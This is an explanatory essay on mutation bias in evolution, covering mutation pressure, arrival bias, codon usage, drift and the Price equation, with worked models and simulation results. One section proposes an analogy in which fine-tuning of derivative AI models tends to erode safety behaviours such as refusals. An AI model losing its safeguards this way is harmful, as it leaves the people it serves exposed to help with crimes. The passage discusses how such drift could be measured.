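# Mutation bias as a directional force in evolution when selection is weak, in organisms and in AI models

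## What mutation bias is, and two ways it could give evolution a direction

Mutation bias is a systematic difference in the rates at which different kinds of heritable change arise. Some changes to DNA happen several times as often as others, for chemical and cellular reasons unrelated to whether the changes are useful. Biologists agree that this bias exists, but disagree about whether it affects the direction of evolution or whether natural selection, the tendency of better-suited variants to leave more offspring, determines the direction whichever mutations arise. A similar question applies to AI models, which people copy, modify and pass on in large numbers.

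### One small population

In an example adapted from *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024), 100 red beetles live in a wood full of hungry birds. Each beetle carries two copies of the gene for colour, one from each parent, so there are 200 copies in all. Then a cell makes an error copying the gene, and a beetle hatches with a dark version of it. Such a change in the DNA sequence is called a mutation, and mutations are the ultimate source of heritable variation. Most single-letter mutations begin as copying errors, but ultraviolet light and some chemicals also damage DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the damage incorrectly.

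Birds find dark beetles harder to spot than red ones, so dark beetles leave more offspring. A type's relative fitness is the average number of offspring it leaves divided by the average for another type. If dark beetles leave 105 offspring for every 100 that red ones leave, their relative fitness is 1.05. Their selection coefficient, s, is that figure minus one, or 0.05. A harmful variant has a negative s. At s = 0.05, the dark version, while still rare, doubles relative to the red about every 14 generations. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues put typical selection coefficients nearer 0.01, at which doubling takes about 70 generations.

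That arithmetic holds only on average. The first dark beetle may drown before it mates. Biologists call such random change in the frequency of variants drift, and it happens in every finite population. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. A new variant with a small advantage s has a roughly 2s chance of fixation, an old approximation that Stoltzfus (2018) also uses in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*. The dark version therefore has about one chance in ten of reaching fixation, and is usually lost despite being useful. A variant that makes no difference to fitness has one chance in 200, the same as any other copy of the gene in the wood.

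Much of the argument about mutation bias is about what happens when selection is weak, which can mean two things. Selection can be weak compared with chance. As a rule of thumb, this happens when population size times the selective advantage, s, is below about 1, so an advantage of 0.001 has very little effect among 100 beetles but a large effect among a million. Selection can also be weak compared with mutation, but this requires s to be smaller than the mutation rate, which is a much stricter condition. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues give a rough mutation rate for humans of one in a million per gene per generation, and an s of 0.001 is a thousand times larger.

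### What counts as a bias

The usual example comes from DNA, whose four letters fall into two families. Adenine and guanine (A and G) are purines, which have a double ring of atoms; cytosine and thymine (C and T) are pyrimidines, which have a single ring. A mutation that swaps a letter for the other member of its family is a transition, and one that crosses between the families is a transversion. Each letter has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so if all changes were equally likely, a third of single-letter mutations would be transitions. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about 54% are, according to Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*. A given transition is therefore a little over twice as likely as a given transversion. Many other species also have an excess of transitions. Cano, Gitschlag and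 colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, attribute its size to every stage of the mutation process: which letters are damaged, how well the cell finds and repairs the damage, which errors the copying enzyme makes and which of them it corrects.

Unequal mutation rates do not by themselves amount to a bias. In *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce and colleagues define bias in terms of expected values. For two kinds of mutation, i and j, with rates μᵢ and μⱼ, there is a bias if E(μᵢ) > E(μⱼ), as there is when i is a transition and j a transversion. If we know only that rates vary from gene to gene, the variance is above zero, but the expected rate is the same for any two genes we pick, so there is no bias. Similarly, a mint is biased if its bent coins all favor heads, but not if some favor heads and others tails at random. The distinction matters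 because some writers use "mutation bias" to mean only that certain genes mutate more than others, which leaves out the excess of transitions, one of the two most commonly cited cases.

A mutation bias can also be a difference in how often different traits arise. A triplet of DNA letters codes for each amino acid in a protein. From the triplet GAT, which codes for aspartate, two single-letter changes lead to glutamate and only one leads to valine. Glutamate would therefore arise twice as often as valine even if every letter change were equally likely. Stoltzfus counts this as a bias in variation like any other, although it comes from how genes map onto traits rather than from the chemistry of copying DNA.

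Mutation bias is compatible with the textbook statement that mutations are random. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* points out that people use "random" to mean that mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and also that they fall evenly across the genome, and often confuse the two. Mutations do not fall evenly. The biologists who built the modern theory of evolution between the 1930s and the 1950s knew this, as Merlin (2010) documents in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*. They used "random" in the first sense.

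A directed mutation is one that occurs in response to an organism's needs. Merlin sets two conditions for it. The mutation must be more probable in an environment where it helps than in one where it is harmful or neutral, and in the environment where it helps, it must be clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations. The excess of transitions meets neither condition, because it occurs whether transitions help or hurt, and it includes harmful transitions as well as beneficial ones.

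The classic evidence against directed mutation is an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli*, exposed each to a virus that kills the bacteria, and counted the survivors. The counts varied enormously, and a few cultures held huge numbers of resistant cells. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the counts should have been broadly similar. Wide variation is expected if resistance arises by accident during growth, before exposure to the virus, because a mutation that happens early leaves many descendants.

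In a later and harder case, researchers starved a strain of *E. coli* that cannot make the amino acid leucine, and the mutation rate rose at the genes involved in making it. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb considered such mutations non-random. Merlin argues persuasively for a more modest reading, in which starvation switches those genes on, this exposes single strands of DNA, and exposed strands mutate more easily whether or not the mutations are useful. A minority still rejects the whole framework. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* defends a theory that the mutations behind adaptation are neither accidents nor responses to need, because complex information elsewhere in the genome shapes their probabilities. The case for mutation bias does not depend on that theory.

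Mutation can be random, in the sense that it occurs regardless of what an organism needs, and still produce some changes more often than others, just as a die loaded toward six lands on six more often than a fair one whatever the player needs. People have nonetheless inferred from this randomness that mutation cannot give evolution a direction. According to Dietrich (2024), in *Review of Mutation, Randomness, and Evolution*, Stoltzfus's book on the subject focuses mainly on how claims about randomness served to sideline mutation as a cause of evolution.

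Mutation bias is also different from the fact that most mutations with an effect are harmful. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues describe a study that introduced random mutations into an RNA virus. Many were lethal, most of the rest were neutral, and only a few had small effects for better or worse. Whether a mutation is harmful depends on the environment, whereas its mutation rate is how often it arises. A mutation can be both common and harmful. There are many more ways to break an eye than to improve one, so mutations that damage eyes arise more often, and in the wood they harm the beetle. If the beetles moved into a dark cave, these mutations would no longer harm them, but the difference in rates would be the same.

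### Mutation pressure and arrival bias

Mutation pressure is the shift in a population's composition caused by the same mutation recurring in one direction. Suppose the birds leave the wood, so colour no longer matters. If red copies of the gene keep turning dark and hardly any turn back, dark copies accumulate without selection. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate that this takes on the order of a million generations at a rate of one in a million per generation. If the birds return and prefer to eat dark beetles, they will remove dark copies faster than mutation can make them, unless the disadvantage of being dark is smaller than the mutation rate. R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two of the founders of population genetics, concluded on these grounds that mutation could not set the course of evolution. But mutation can also influence that course through drift. In a small enough population,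 slightly harmful variants can reach fixation by luck, and the more common mutations have more chances to do so.

Arrival bias is the effect on evolution of some new variants appearing sooner or more often than others. It acts before selection can favor one variant over another. Suppose birds are hunting beetles that are all red, and two mutations that haven't yet appeared would help: one to dark, which hides a beetle on bark, and one to green, which hides it on leaves. If the dark mutation arises five times as often and the two are equally useful, the odds are about five to one that dark takes hold first, provided that useful mutations are rare enough to come along one at a time. Selection, which may be very strong, then spreads the dark mutation through the population, but the beetles become dark rather than green because of the difference in mutation rates. Biologists call the result mutation-biased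 adaptation.

Stoltzfus explains the condition with two kinds of restaurant. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry, regardless of the proportions. On a sushi conveyor, the dishes pass one at a time, and the customer accepts or refuses each. If salmon outnumbers tuna five to one, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon. The buffet represents a population that already holds all the relevant variants, where selection favours the fittest, and the conveyor represents a population waiting for new mutations. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* calls the second case "first come, first served", and notes that this applies less as useful mutations become common, because the fittest is then the most likely to win regardless of the bias.

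Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, used a simple model to show that arrival bias can matter even when mutation rates are tiny compared with selection coefficients. Mutation pressure needs mutation rates that are high relative to selection, whereas arrival bias, as *Constructive neutral evolution* stresses, depends on new variants entering the population only rarely.

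People in this dispute often treat the two as one. In *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, Svensson and Berger (2019) report "little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptive evolution", but they allow that it can interact with selection when populations are small and have little existing genetic variation. Cano and colleagues, replying to a later restatement of the sceptical case, object to the demand that mutation rates "alone" should have a strong influence on adaptation. Nobody on their side thinks adaptation happens without selection. They point out that an economist who blames a drought for crop prices does not mean that the drought acted alone.

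They are right about this. The claim that mutation bias steers evolution alone depends on mutation pressure, and the sceptics have good reason to think that the conditions for it are demanding. Mutation bias could also steer evolution together with selection, by affecting which of several useful variants spreads. This is a separate claim, and evidence against steering alone does not count against it. Svensson and Berger's concession comes close to granting it. The remaining disagreement is about conditions. Cano and colleagues deny that arrival bias requires small populations, weak selection or high mutation rates, though both sides accept that mutation bias has little effect where the relevant variants are already plentiful. Only observation can settle how often populations in nature adapt from new mutations instead of ones already present in the population.

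### The comparison with AI models

Applying these ideas to AI requires an analogy between models and organisms. After a developer releases a base model, other people make derivatives of it by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with other models or compressing it. In the analogy, fine-tuning corresponds to mutation, copying and adoption to reproduction, and users' choices to selection. A mutation bias would be a tendency of further training to weaken a model's safety, such as its refusal to help with a crime, more often than it strengthens it, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Selection would be weak if users chose models for their price and skill and hardly considered their values. Under those conditions, something like mutation pressure might shift a whole population of models, and something like arrival bias might affect which improved derivative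 people adopt first. The analogy is weak for deliberate changes, because a developer who wants a safer model can train for one, which is much closer to directed mutation (mutation toward what an organism needs) than anything biologists have found in DNA. The analogy looks most plausible for the unintended side effects of fine-tuning, but even there it has to be tested by measuring whether those side effects tend to weaken or strengthen safety and what users actually choose.

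## Theory of mutation pressure: when a steady bias exceeds selection

Haldane and Fisher relied on what biologists knew around 1930 about the size of mutation rates and selective advantages when they concluded that mutation could not set the course of evolution.

### The argument from small mutation rates

Haldane's argument about mutation and selection appeared in 1927, 1932 and 1933. The 1933 version, reprinted in Haldane (1990), *Selected Genetic Papers*, is the easiest to follow. Suppose that one type leaves 1 − s offspring for every one that a fitter type leaves, and that mutation turns the fitter form of a gene into the less fit form with probability u per generation. (Haldane wrote k for s and p for u.) The less fit form then spreads through only a small part of the population, unless u is about as large as s or larger. Haldane used measurements from eight maize genes to set an upper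 limit on u of one in a thousand for an ordinary gene. A selective disadvantage of one in a thousand would be very hard to detect in the field, yet it is enough to stop such a mutation from spreading very far.

Two researchers had repeatedly produced the same mutations by heating fruit-fly larvae, at rates that Haldane guessed were above one in a hundred. But the heat killed many of the larvae and sterilized many more. Haldane thought conditions this harsh were more likely to wipe out a species than to direct its evolution.

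In *The Causes of Evolution*, Haldane (1932) posed a dilemma for anyone who believed that unknown internal causes make organisms vary in a definite direction. If such a cause changed a large proportion of individuals in every generation, an ordinary breeding experiment would reveal it. If it changed only a few, very mild selection would keep the new character from spreading. Even over millions of generations, a slow internal cause could therefore produce only characters that make practically no difference to survival.

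The main target was orthogenesis, the theory that lineages evolve in a set direction because of internal tendencies. Its supporters pointed to fossil series in which horns or bodies grew steadily larger until the animals died out. Haldane thought that competition between members of the same species could explain many of these cases, but admitted he had no good explanation for the exaggerated coiling of the fossil oyster *Gryphaea*.

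Fisher was more sweeping. In his 1930 book, quoted by Stoltzfus, he wrote that theories "must be set aside" if they give whatever controls mutation "a power of directing the course of evolution". Julian Huxley, George Gaylord Simpson, Ernst Mayr and E. B. Ford later used the argument, and Stephen Jay Gould still cited it in 2002. According to Stoltzfus, the historian William Provine counted it among the vital contributions of mathematical genetics to modern evolutionary theory, because it seemed to eliminate the theory's rivals.

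The argument was appealing because comparing two numbers seemed to settle the matter for all lineages, without anyone having to reconstruct the history of even one. However, the conclusion applies only where those numbers hold.

Haldane's own version was narrower than the one later writers relied on. He expected relative mutation rates to decide which of two equally fit forms of a gene becomes common. His example was the snail *Cepaea*, whose shell may be banded or plain. The proportions in England had hardly changed in a few thousand years, so any difference in fitness had to be far below one in a thousand. If the banded form of the gene mutates less often than the plain form, most British *Cepaea* will eventually be banded. Haldane thought such cases were perhaps rare. A more important exception was the useless organ, such as a whale's pelvis, which should shrink very slowly because most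 mutations that affect an organ reduce it.

Stoltzfus and Cano and colleagues object that the whole argument concerns variants already in the population, and that the introduction of new ones needs separate treatment. Their objection is about arrival bias and does not change the arithmetic of mutation pressure. Working through that arithmetic in full shows how much depends on the size of u.

### Two states, sound and degraded

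Suppose that every individual is either sound or degraded, and let x be the degraded share of the population. In each generation a fraction u of the sound become degraded and a fraction v of the degraded become sound again. Without selection, the degraded share in the next generation is

x′ = x(1 − v) + (1 − x)u

The share stops changing when the losses equal the gains, that is, when vx = u(1 − x). Solving for x gives the balance point:

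x* = u/(u + v)

Subtracting x* from both sides of the first equation gives

x′ − x* = (1 − u − v)(x − x*)

The gap between the current share and the balance point shrinks to (1 − u − v) times its previous size each generation, wherever the population starts.

The ratio of u to v determines the degraded share the population tends toward, and their sum determines how fast it gets there. If u is one in a million and v is a tenth of that, the degraded share tends to 10/11, or 91%, but closing half the gap takes about 630,000 generations. If u is one in ten and v is one in a hundred, the share still tends to 91%, but closing half the gap takes about six generations.

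Now add selection. Let degraded individuals leave 1 − s offspring for every one that a sound individual leaves, and let v = 0, so that nothing degraded ever recovers. Average fitness is then 1 − sx. If y is the sound share (y = 1 − x), selection first raises it to y/(1 − sx), and mutation then removes a fraction u:

y′ = y(1 − u)/(1 − sx)

The sound share holds steady when 1 − u = 1 − sx, which means

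x = u/s

A share cannot exceed 1, so this balance exists only if s is greater than u. If u equals or exceeds s, then 1 − u is smaller than 1 − sx as long as any sound individuals remain, so the sound share falls every generation towards zero.

The threshold lies there because of how the last few sound individuals fare in an otherwise degraded population. Each generation, their advantage multiplies their share by 1/(1 − s), and mutation multiplies it by 1 − u. They recover only if the product is above 1, which requires s to exceed u.

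This derivation assumes each individual has one copy of the gene. Haldane noted that the conclusion also holds in organisms with two copies, whether the harmful version is dominant or recessive. A fully recessive version harms only individuals who inherit it twice, so it can persist in carriers, and its frequency settles at the square root of u/s, which is much higher than u/s. But the share of individuals it harms is the square of that frequency, which is again u/s.

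The table gives the final degraded share for two values of u, still with v = 0.

| Disadvantage of the degraded state (s) | u = one in a million | u = one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.0005% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 20% |

Both columns use the same formula. In the first, a disadvantage of only 0.1% keeps degradation down to one individual in a thousand. In the second, a disadvantage of 1% makes no difference to the outcome, and even a disadvantage of 50%, which is enormous in biology, leaves a fifth of the population degraded.

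Recovery makes the threshold less sharp but does not eliminate it. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.01, the degraded share settles at 91% without selection, 86% when s = 0.05, and 47% when s = 0.2. Some sound individuals always remain because mutation keeps producing them.

Haldane and Fisher were right that genes ordinarily mutate at rates far below one in ten. But the same algebra applies to anything that people or machines copy by other means, including AI models, and for these the mutation rate u has to be measured. A bias can overcome substantial selection only if u is high, so such a bias should be easy to see in a short experiment.

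### Drift and codon usage

So far we have assumed a population so large that chance plays no part. In a finite population, a bias can also prevail through drift, and in that case the absolute size of u hardly matters.

Biologists developed this theory to explain codon usage. Codons are the DNA triplets that code for amino acids. Most amino acids have several synonymous codons, but cells use some more than others. The preference is related to how strongly the cell expresses a gene and to the supply of tRNAs, the molecules that match each codon and deliver its amino acid. *Population genetic model for the evolution of synonymous codon usage* credits Kimura, Li and Bulmer with interpreting the pattern as the joint result of selection, mutation bias and drift. Bulmer's paper, *The selection-mutation-drift theory of synonymous codon usage* (1991), applies this interpretation to single-celled organisms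 and attributes the stronger preferences in highly expressed genes to stronger selection for efficient translation.

Michael Lynch's chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) derives the same formula by counting switches. Take one site in the genome with two possible states, a preferred codon and an unpreferred one. If mutations are rare, nearly every member of the population has the same codon at that site nearly all the time. Occasionally a mutation to the other codon arises and spreads to everyone. Let p be the share of time that the population spends with the preferred codon, u the mutation rate away from it, v the rate back, N the population size, and φ the probability that a new mutation reaches fixation. Over a long period there must be as many switches in one direction as in the other:

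p · N · u · φ(harmful) = (1 − p) · N · v · φ(beneficial)

A standard result in population genetics is that φ(beneficial)/φ(harmful) = exp(S), where S = 2Ns for organisms with one copy of each gene. Substituting this and solving for p gives the Li-Bulmer formula:

p = v · exp(S)/(v · exp(S) + u)

Strictly, the N in S is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the number of individuals.

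Suppose mutation away from the preferred codon is three times as frequent as mutation back, so u/v = 3. With no selection (S = 0), the preferred codon has a share of 25%, as in the two-state model. Its share rises to 47.5% at S = 1, still less than half, and to 87% at S = 3. The two codons are equally common when exp(S) equals u/v, which here happens at an S of about 1.1. This share is also the proportion of similar sites across the genome that have the preferred codon at any one time.

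The test that Haldane and Fisher used gives a different result. If s is one in 100,000 and the mutation rate is about one in a hundred million, selection is a thousand times as strong as mutation, and the formula u/s predicts a share of around 0.1% for the unpreferred codon. But in a population of 50,000, S is only 1, and with a threefold mutation bias the unpreferred codon has a share of more than half. In a population of 150,000, with the same mutation rates and the same s, its share is 13%. The low mutation rate does not protect the preferred codon, because the overall rate scales mutation in both directions equally and cancels out.

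Real genomes fall within this range. Lynch's chapter reports that selection for the letters G and C at silent sites, where a change leaves the amino acid the same, typically has Ns between 0.1 and 1. With a threefold mutation bias in the opposite direction, G or C would occupy 29% to 71% of these sites.

People often call this mutation pressure, which is a little misleading. Stoltzfus points out that recurrent mutation is much too slow to carry a codon to fixation by itself. Drift carries it to fixation, and mutation determines how often each codon arises. So the Li-Bulmer result shows that Haldane and Fisher left out a way for a bias to have a large effect at very low mutation rates, as long as selection is weak compared with drift. It does not refute their answer to the question they asked.

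According to Lynch's chapter, the formula also holds only up to an Nu of about 0.01, or roughly one new mutation at the site every hundred generations. Above that, populations increasingly contain both states at once, and the preferred share falls below what the formula gives. When Nu exceeds 1, the share approaches v/(u + v), as if there were no selection. This is the earlier threshold again, since s is only 15% of u when, for example, S is 3 and Nu is 10.

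### Why small populations should perform worse

Lynch applies the same reasoning to the performance of proteins and cells, where the bias is toward mutations that impair performance rather than improve it. Some of the evidence comes from mutation-accumulation experiments, in which researchers start many identical lines and breed each generation from only one or two individuals. With so few parents, selection has almost no effect on mutations that change fitness by less than 25%, so they accumulate by chance. In these experiments, growth rate and other components of fitness slowly decline across diverse species.

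In nature, effective population sizes range from about ten thousand to a billion. For a mutation that reduces fitness by one part in a million, S is 0.02 in the smallest of these populations and the mutation is practically neutral. In the largest, S is 2,000 and selection almost always prevents the mutation from becoming fixed. If many mutations have effects this small and most are harmful, species with small populations should end up with less refined proteins than species with large ones, even under identical selection. The drift barrier is Lynch's term for the point at which selection becomes too weak to bring further improvement. Lynch's earlier paper *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* treats mutation bias and the barrier, which exists even without bias, as separate reasons why traits miss their optimum.

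Even without a mutation bias, mutation can pull a trait down from its maximum, because fewer genotypes produce the maximum than intermediate values. Suppose that four sites affect a trait, each either plus or minus, and that mutation is equally frequent in both directions. Of the 16 possible genotypes, one has four pluses and six have two. A population with four pluses can mutate only downwards, and without selection it would spend one sixteenth of its time in that state. For two sites, Lynch's chapter places the optimum at 1.5 pluses, so that one plus and two pluses are equally fit. If mutation to minus is three times as frequent as mutation to plus, the population spends six times as long with one plus as with two. The bias contributes a factor of three, and the other factor of two arises because there are two ways to have one plus. Increasing the population size does not remove this difference,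 because the two states are equally fit.

Linkage weakens selection further because when many sites on a stretch of DNA are always inherited together, a good mutation often comes with bad ones, and selection cannot act on each separately. Lynch's chapter gives an example in which each site has an s of one in 100,000. If the sites recombine freely, nearly all of them should be in the better state once the population exceeds 500,000. In simulations with complete linkage at that population size, the vast majority were in the worse state.

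The size of the effect in any particular trait remains uncertain. According to the chapter, nobody knows what fraction of mutations have effects below one in 100,000, or below one in a million, and the prediction depends on these mutations. Most measurements are also of overall fitness, so we can learn little from them about specific features of the cell.

### Traits that vary continuously

Body size and many other traits vary continuously and depend on many genes. Biologists often assume that selection favours an intermediate value of such a trait and pulls the average back more strongly the further it is from that optimum. A steady mutation bias then shifts the average only until the two forces balance. Suppose mutation lowers the average by 0.001 units per generation, and selection restores 2% of the average's distance from the optimum. The average falls until it is 0.05 units below the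 optimum, where 2% of the distance equals 0.001, and then stays there. Without selection, it would fall by one unit every thousand generations.

Cano and colleagues report that the published models find roughly this. Waxman and Peck (2003), Zhang and Hill (2008) and Charlesworth (2013) each modeled biased mutation in a single trait with a selected optimum. In such a model, the bias can only shift the trait's average away from the optimum, and the shift is small. Cano and colleagues also note that the standard model of quantitative genetics does not include mutation bias, and that few people have studied the question.

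Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, give reasons for thinking that the displacement is sometimes much larger. They modelled asexual populations in which a trait depends on up to 10,000 completely linked sites and fitness follows a bell-shaped curve around the optimum. Their approximation for the long-run average is

average = (κ · optimum + neutral value)/(κ + 1)

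where the neutral value is the average that mutation alone would produce, and κ (kappa) measures how tightly selection confines the trait compared with mutation and drift. κ increases with population size and with the strength of selection. Take 100 sites that each add one unit when in the plus state, with mutation to minus three times as frequent as mutation to plus. The neutral value is 25. If the optimum is 50, the average is 37.5 when κ is 1, 47.5 when κ is 9, and 49.75 when κ is 99.

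The earlier models and this one do not really conflict, because a bias displaces the average only slightly when selection confines the trait tightly, but much further when selection confines it loosely. Lynch and Menor find that a directional bias across many linked sites can greatly reduce the effective population size, which weakens selection and moves the average further from the optimum. They find especially large differences between small and large populations when the optimum lies near or beyond the most extreme value that mutation can produce.

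Even a large displacement is not a trend, because the average eventually stops moving. In a population that is permanently below its optimum, selection favors higher values in every generation, so a biologist who measured that selection might well expect the trait to increase. Mutation undoes the gain each time, so the trait does not increase.

Xue and colleagues (2015) did obtain a lasting trend. According to Cano and colleagues, the model was non-standard because fitness depended mainly on latent traits, which are underlying traits other than the one being measured. Selection then acts mostly on the latent traits, so a mutation bias can keep moving the measured trait in one direction for a long time. How often real traits have this structure is an open question, but the result shows that the small displacements in the earlier models depend on the assumption that selection acts directly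 on the measured trait.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 puts selection and biased change into a single account. Let z be the value of a trait in each individual, w the number of offspring that the individual leaves, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the average difference between the individual's offspring and the individual. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is

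Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

The first term, selection, is positive when individuals with higher z leave more offspring. The second, the transmission term, is the average change in z between parents and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. If inheritance errors are as likely to raise z as to lower it, and by the same amounts, this term averages to zero. A steady bias in these errors makes it positive or negative. The equation is true by definition for anything that leaves copies, so it shows which two quantities to compare but cannot predict which will be larger.

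Suppose 80 of 100 individuals are sound (z = 1) and 20 are degraded (z = 0). Sound individuals leave one offspring on average and degraded ones leave 0.95, so s is 0.05 and w̄ is 0.99. One in ten offspring of sound parents is degraded, and degraded parents have only degraded offspring. Selection alone would raise the sound share from 80% to 80.8%, so the first term is +0.008. The transmission term is 0.8 × (−0.1)/0.99, or −0.081. The sound share therefore falls by 7.3 percentage points, to 72.7%, even though selection favours sound individuals.

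If degraded individuals instead leave half an offspring on average, s is 0.5 and w̄ is 0.9. The two terms become +0.089 and −0.089, so the degraded share stays at 20%, which is u/s. If s goes back to 0.05 but only one in a million offspring of sound parents is degraded, the selection term is ten thousand times as large as the transmission term, the situation Haldane and Fisher had in mind.

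## Theory of arrival bias: which useful variant appears first

The Haldane-Fisher argument concerns variants already present in a population. In Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's 2001 model, the population starts with neither of two useful variants and has to wait for mutation to supply one.

### A common mutation against a better one

Take the red beetles again, with two mutations that would help them, one to dark and one to green. This time green gives the larger advantage, but dark arises more often. Let u be the mutation rate and s the selection coefficient, with subscripts d and g for the two colours. Two ratios describe the contest:

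B = u_d/u_g (how many times as often dark arises)

K = s_g/s_d (how many times as large green's advantage is)

For simplicity, let each beetle carry one copy of the gene. In a population of N beetles, an average of N·u_d dark mutants appear per generation. Chance eliminates most of them, and each has a roughly 2s_d probability of fixation. Dark mutants that will go on to take over the population therefore arise at the rate

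R_d = N · u_d · 2s_d

and the rate for green has the same form. Now suppose that mutations are so rare that each one reaches fixation or disappears before the next arrives. Dark and green beetles then never compete with each other. The population takes the colour of whichever successful mutant comes first, and the odds of dark over green are the ratio of the two rates:

R_d/R_g = (N · u_d · 2s_d)/(N · u_g · 2s_g) = B/K

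Biologists call these conditions the origin-fixation regime, because evolution then consists of separate events in which a variant originates and spreads through the whole population. The less useful colour is the more likely outcome whenever B is larger than K.

Suppose that in a population of 1,000 beetles, the dark mutation arises at a rate of one in 100,000 and has an s of 0.01, while the green mutation arises a sixteenth as often and has an s of 0.02. A dark mutant appears about once in 100 generations and one in 50 succeeds, so the average wait for a successful one is 5,000 generations. A green mutant appears about once in 1,600 generations and one in 25 succeeds, so the average wait is 40,000 generations. The first successful mutant is therefore eight times as likely to be dark as green. Selection favours green, since each green mutant is twice as likely to succeed as a dark one, but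 dark mutants arise 16 times as often.

Stoltzfus stresses that, in this formula, doubling the mutation rate to a variant improves its odds exactly as much as doubling its probability of fixation. Haldane's test was whether u is as large as s. B/K instead compares mutation rates with each other and selection coefficients with each other, so it does not matter that every u is much smaller than every s.

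### What the simulations found

The formula is exact only as mutations become vanishingly rare, so Stoltzfus simulated the model under less ideal conditions. The common mutation had a rate of one in 100,000 per generation and an s of 0.01, and the better one had an s of 0.02. He varied B from 1 to 1,000 by lowering the rate of the better mutation, varied the population from 100 to a million, and ran each combination hundreds of times. The outcomes stayed close to B/K in populations of 100 and 1,000. They departed from it in larger populations, but a larger mutation bias still produced the common outcome more often.

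Stoltzfus then kept the population at 1,000 and K at 2 while raising the larger selection coefficient from 0.001 to 0.2. The odds barely changed, whether B was 1, 4 or 16, because stronger selection raises both probabilities of fixation by the same factor, which cancels out of the odds. A greater difference between the two advantages would weaken the bias, but very strong selection tends to reduce the effect of that difference. By the approximation that Cano and colleagues use, an s of 0.3 gives a probability of fixation of 0.45 and an s of 0.9 gives 0.83, so a threefold difference in advantage becomes less than a twofold difference in the probability of fixation.

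Lowering the mutation rate did not weaken the effect either. As Stoltzfus reduced it, the odds for B values of 1, 4, 16 and 64 converged on 0.5, 2, 8 and 32, which are exactly B/K. The bias has its full effect in this model only when mutation is rare, contrary to the older reasoning that mutation should matter less as it becomes rarer.

### When the population already has both variants

Mutation bias made essentially no difference when both variants were present at the start. Stoltzfus repeated the simulations with each variant starting at a frequency of 0.5%, and again at 1%, with B still ranging up to 1,000.

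The population now resembles Stoltzfus's buffet, where both colours are present at once, rather than his sushi conveyor, where mutants arrive one at a time. On the conveyor, green's double advantage only makes each green mutant twice as likely to succeed as a dark one, but here the advantage compounds every generation. With selection coefficients of 0.02 for green and 0.01 for dark, green doubles relative to dark about every 70 generations and increases about a thousandfold relative to dark in 700. Green almost always replaces dark, as long as neither colour dies out by chance while it is rare.

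New mutations have little effect on this. At a rate of one in 100,000 per generation, mutation takes 500 generations to produce as many dark beetles as a population starts with when 0.5% of its beetles are dark.

The simulation gave both variants the same start, although the more common mutation would usually have left more copies in the population beforehand. This head start helps less than one might expect. If dark starts at 0.5% and green at a sixteenth of that, green catches up in about 280 generations, after its frequency relative to dark has doubled four times, while both are still below 10%. A head start protects dark only if green is so rare that it is absent or soon lost, and then the outcome again depends on which variant arrives first.

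B rose a thousandfold in the buffet simulations without any effect, so Stoltzfus concludes that a difference in mutation rates cannot be sufficient by itself. He argues that the cause is a bias in the introduction of new variants, and a population that already has all the relevant variants does not depend on new ones being introduced.

### How the effect fades as mutations become plentiful

Many populations fall between these extremes. They lack the useful variants at first, but mutation soon produces several at once. Stoltzfus notes that the model has no general mathematical solution in this range. A rough calculation for a million beetles, with the same selection coefficients, shows what happens.

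A successful dark mutant now appears about every five generations. If B is 16, a successful green one appears about every 40. Dark starts earlier, but green grows faster and overtakes it after about 350 generations, when each colour makes up only around 3% of the population. Green wins, even though B/K still gives odds of eight to one in favour of dark. If B is 1,000, a successful green mutant appears only about every 2,500 generations, and dark takes over in about 700. Dark then usually wins, though the odds are much lower than the 500 to one that B/K would give. When the supply of mutations is large, it therefore takes a larger bias to change the outcome.

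Biologists call this competition between beneficial mutations in separate asexual lineages clonal interference. Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, measured its effect in a more realistic model. They simulated a gene of 500 codons in which some protein-altering mutations were beneficial, with an average s of 0.03, and the rest were harmful, with effects twice as large on average. They ran the simulation until one sequence had spread to the whole population, recorded the beneficial mutations in it, and repeated this 1,000 times for each data set.

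They summarized the influence of mutation in a single number, β (beta). The frequency of a type of change among successful mutations is proportional to its mutation rate raised to the power β. If β is 1, a type that arises four times as often succeeds four times as often. If β is 0.5, it succeeds twice as often, and if β is 0, the mutation rate makes no difference.

The result depended on the mutation supply, which is the population size times the mutation rate. According to the 2023 review by Cano and colleagues, β was about 1 at a supply of 0.0001 and eventually fell to 0 as the supply increased, with most of the fall between 0.01 and 1. Mutation bias therefore keeps much of its influence well outside the strict origin-fixation regime, but a hundredfold increase in population size can remove most of that influence.

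Cano and colleagues found that, at low and intermediate mutation supply, their predictions matched the simulated outcomes better when a larger share of mutations was beneficial, although more competition among beneficial mutations might be expected to worsen the match. A change in one of the basic mutation rates affects about 60 kinds of amino acid change at once. If only a handful of mutations are useful, most of those 60 are irrelevant, and the outcome depends more on the particular benefits of that handful. When useful mutations are spread widely across the gene, the broad pattern of mutation rates has more influence on the outcome.

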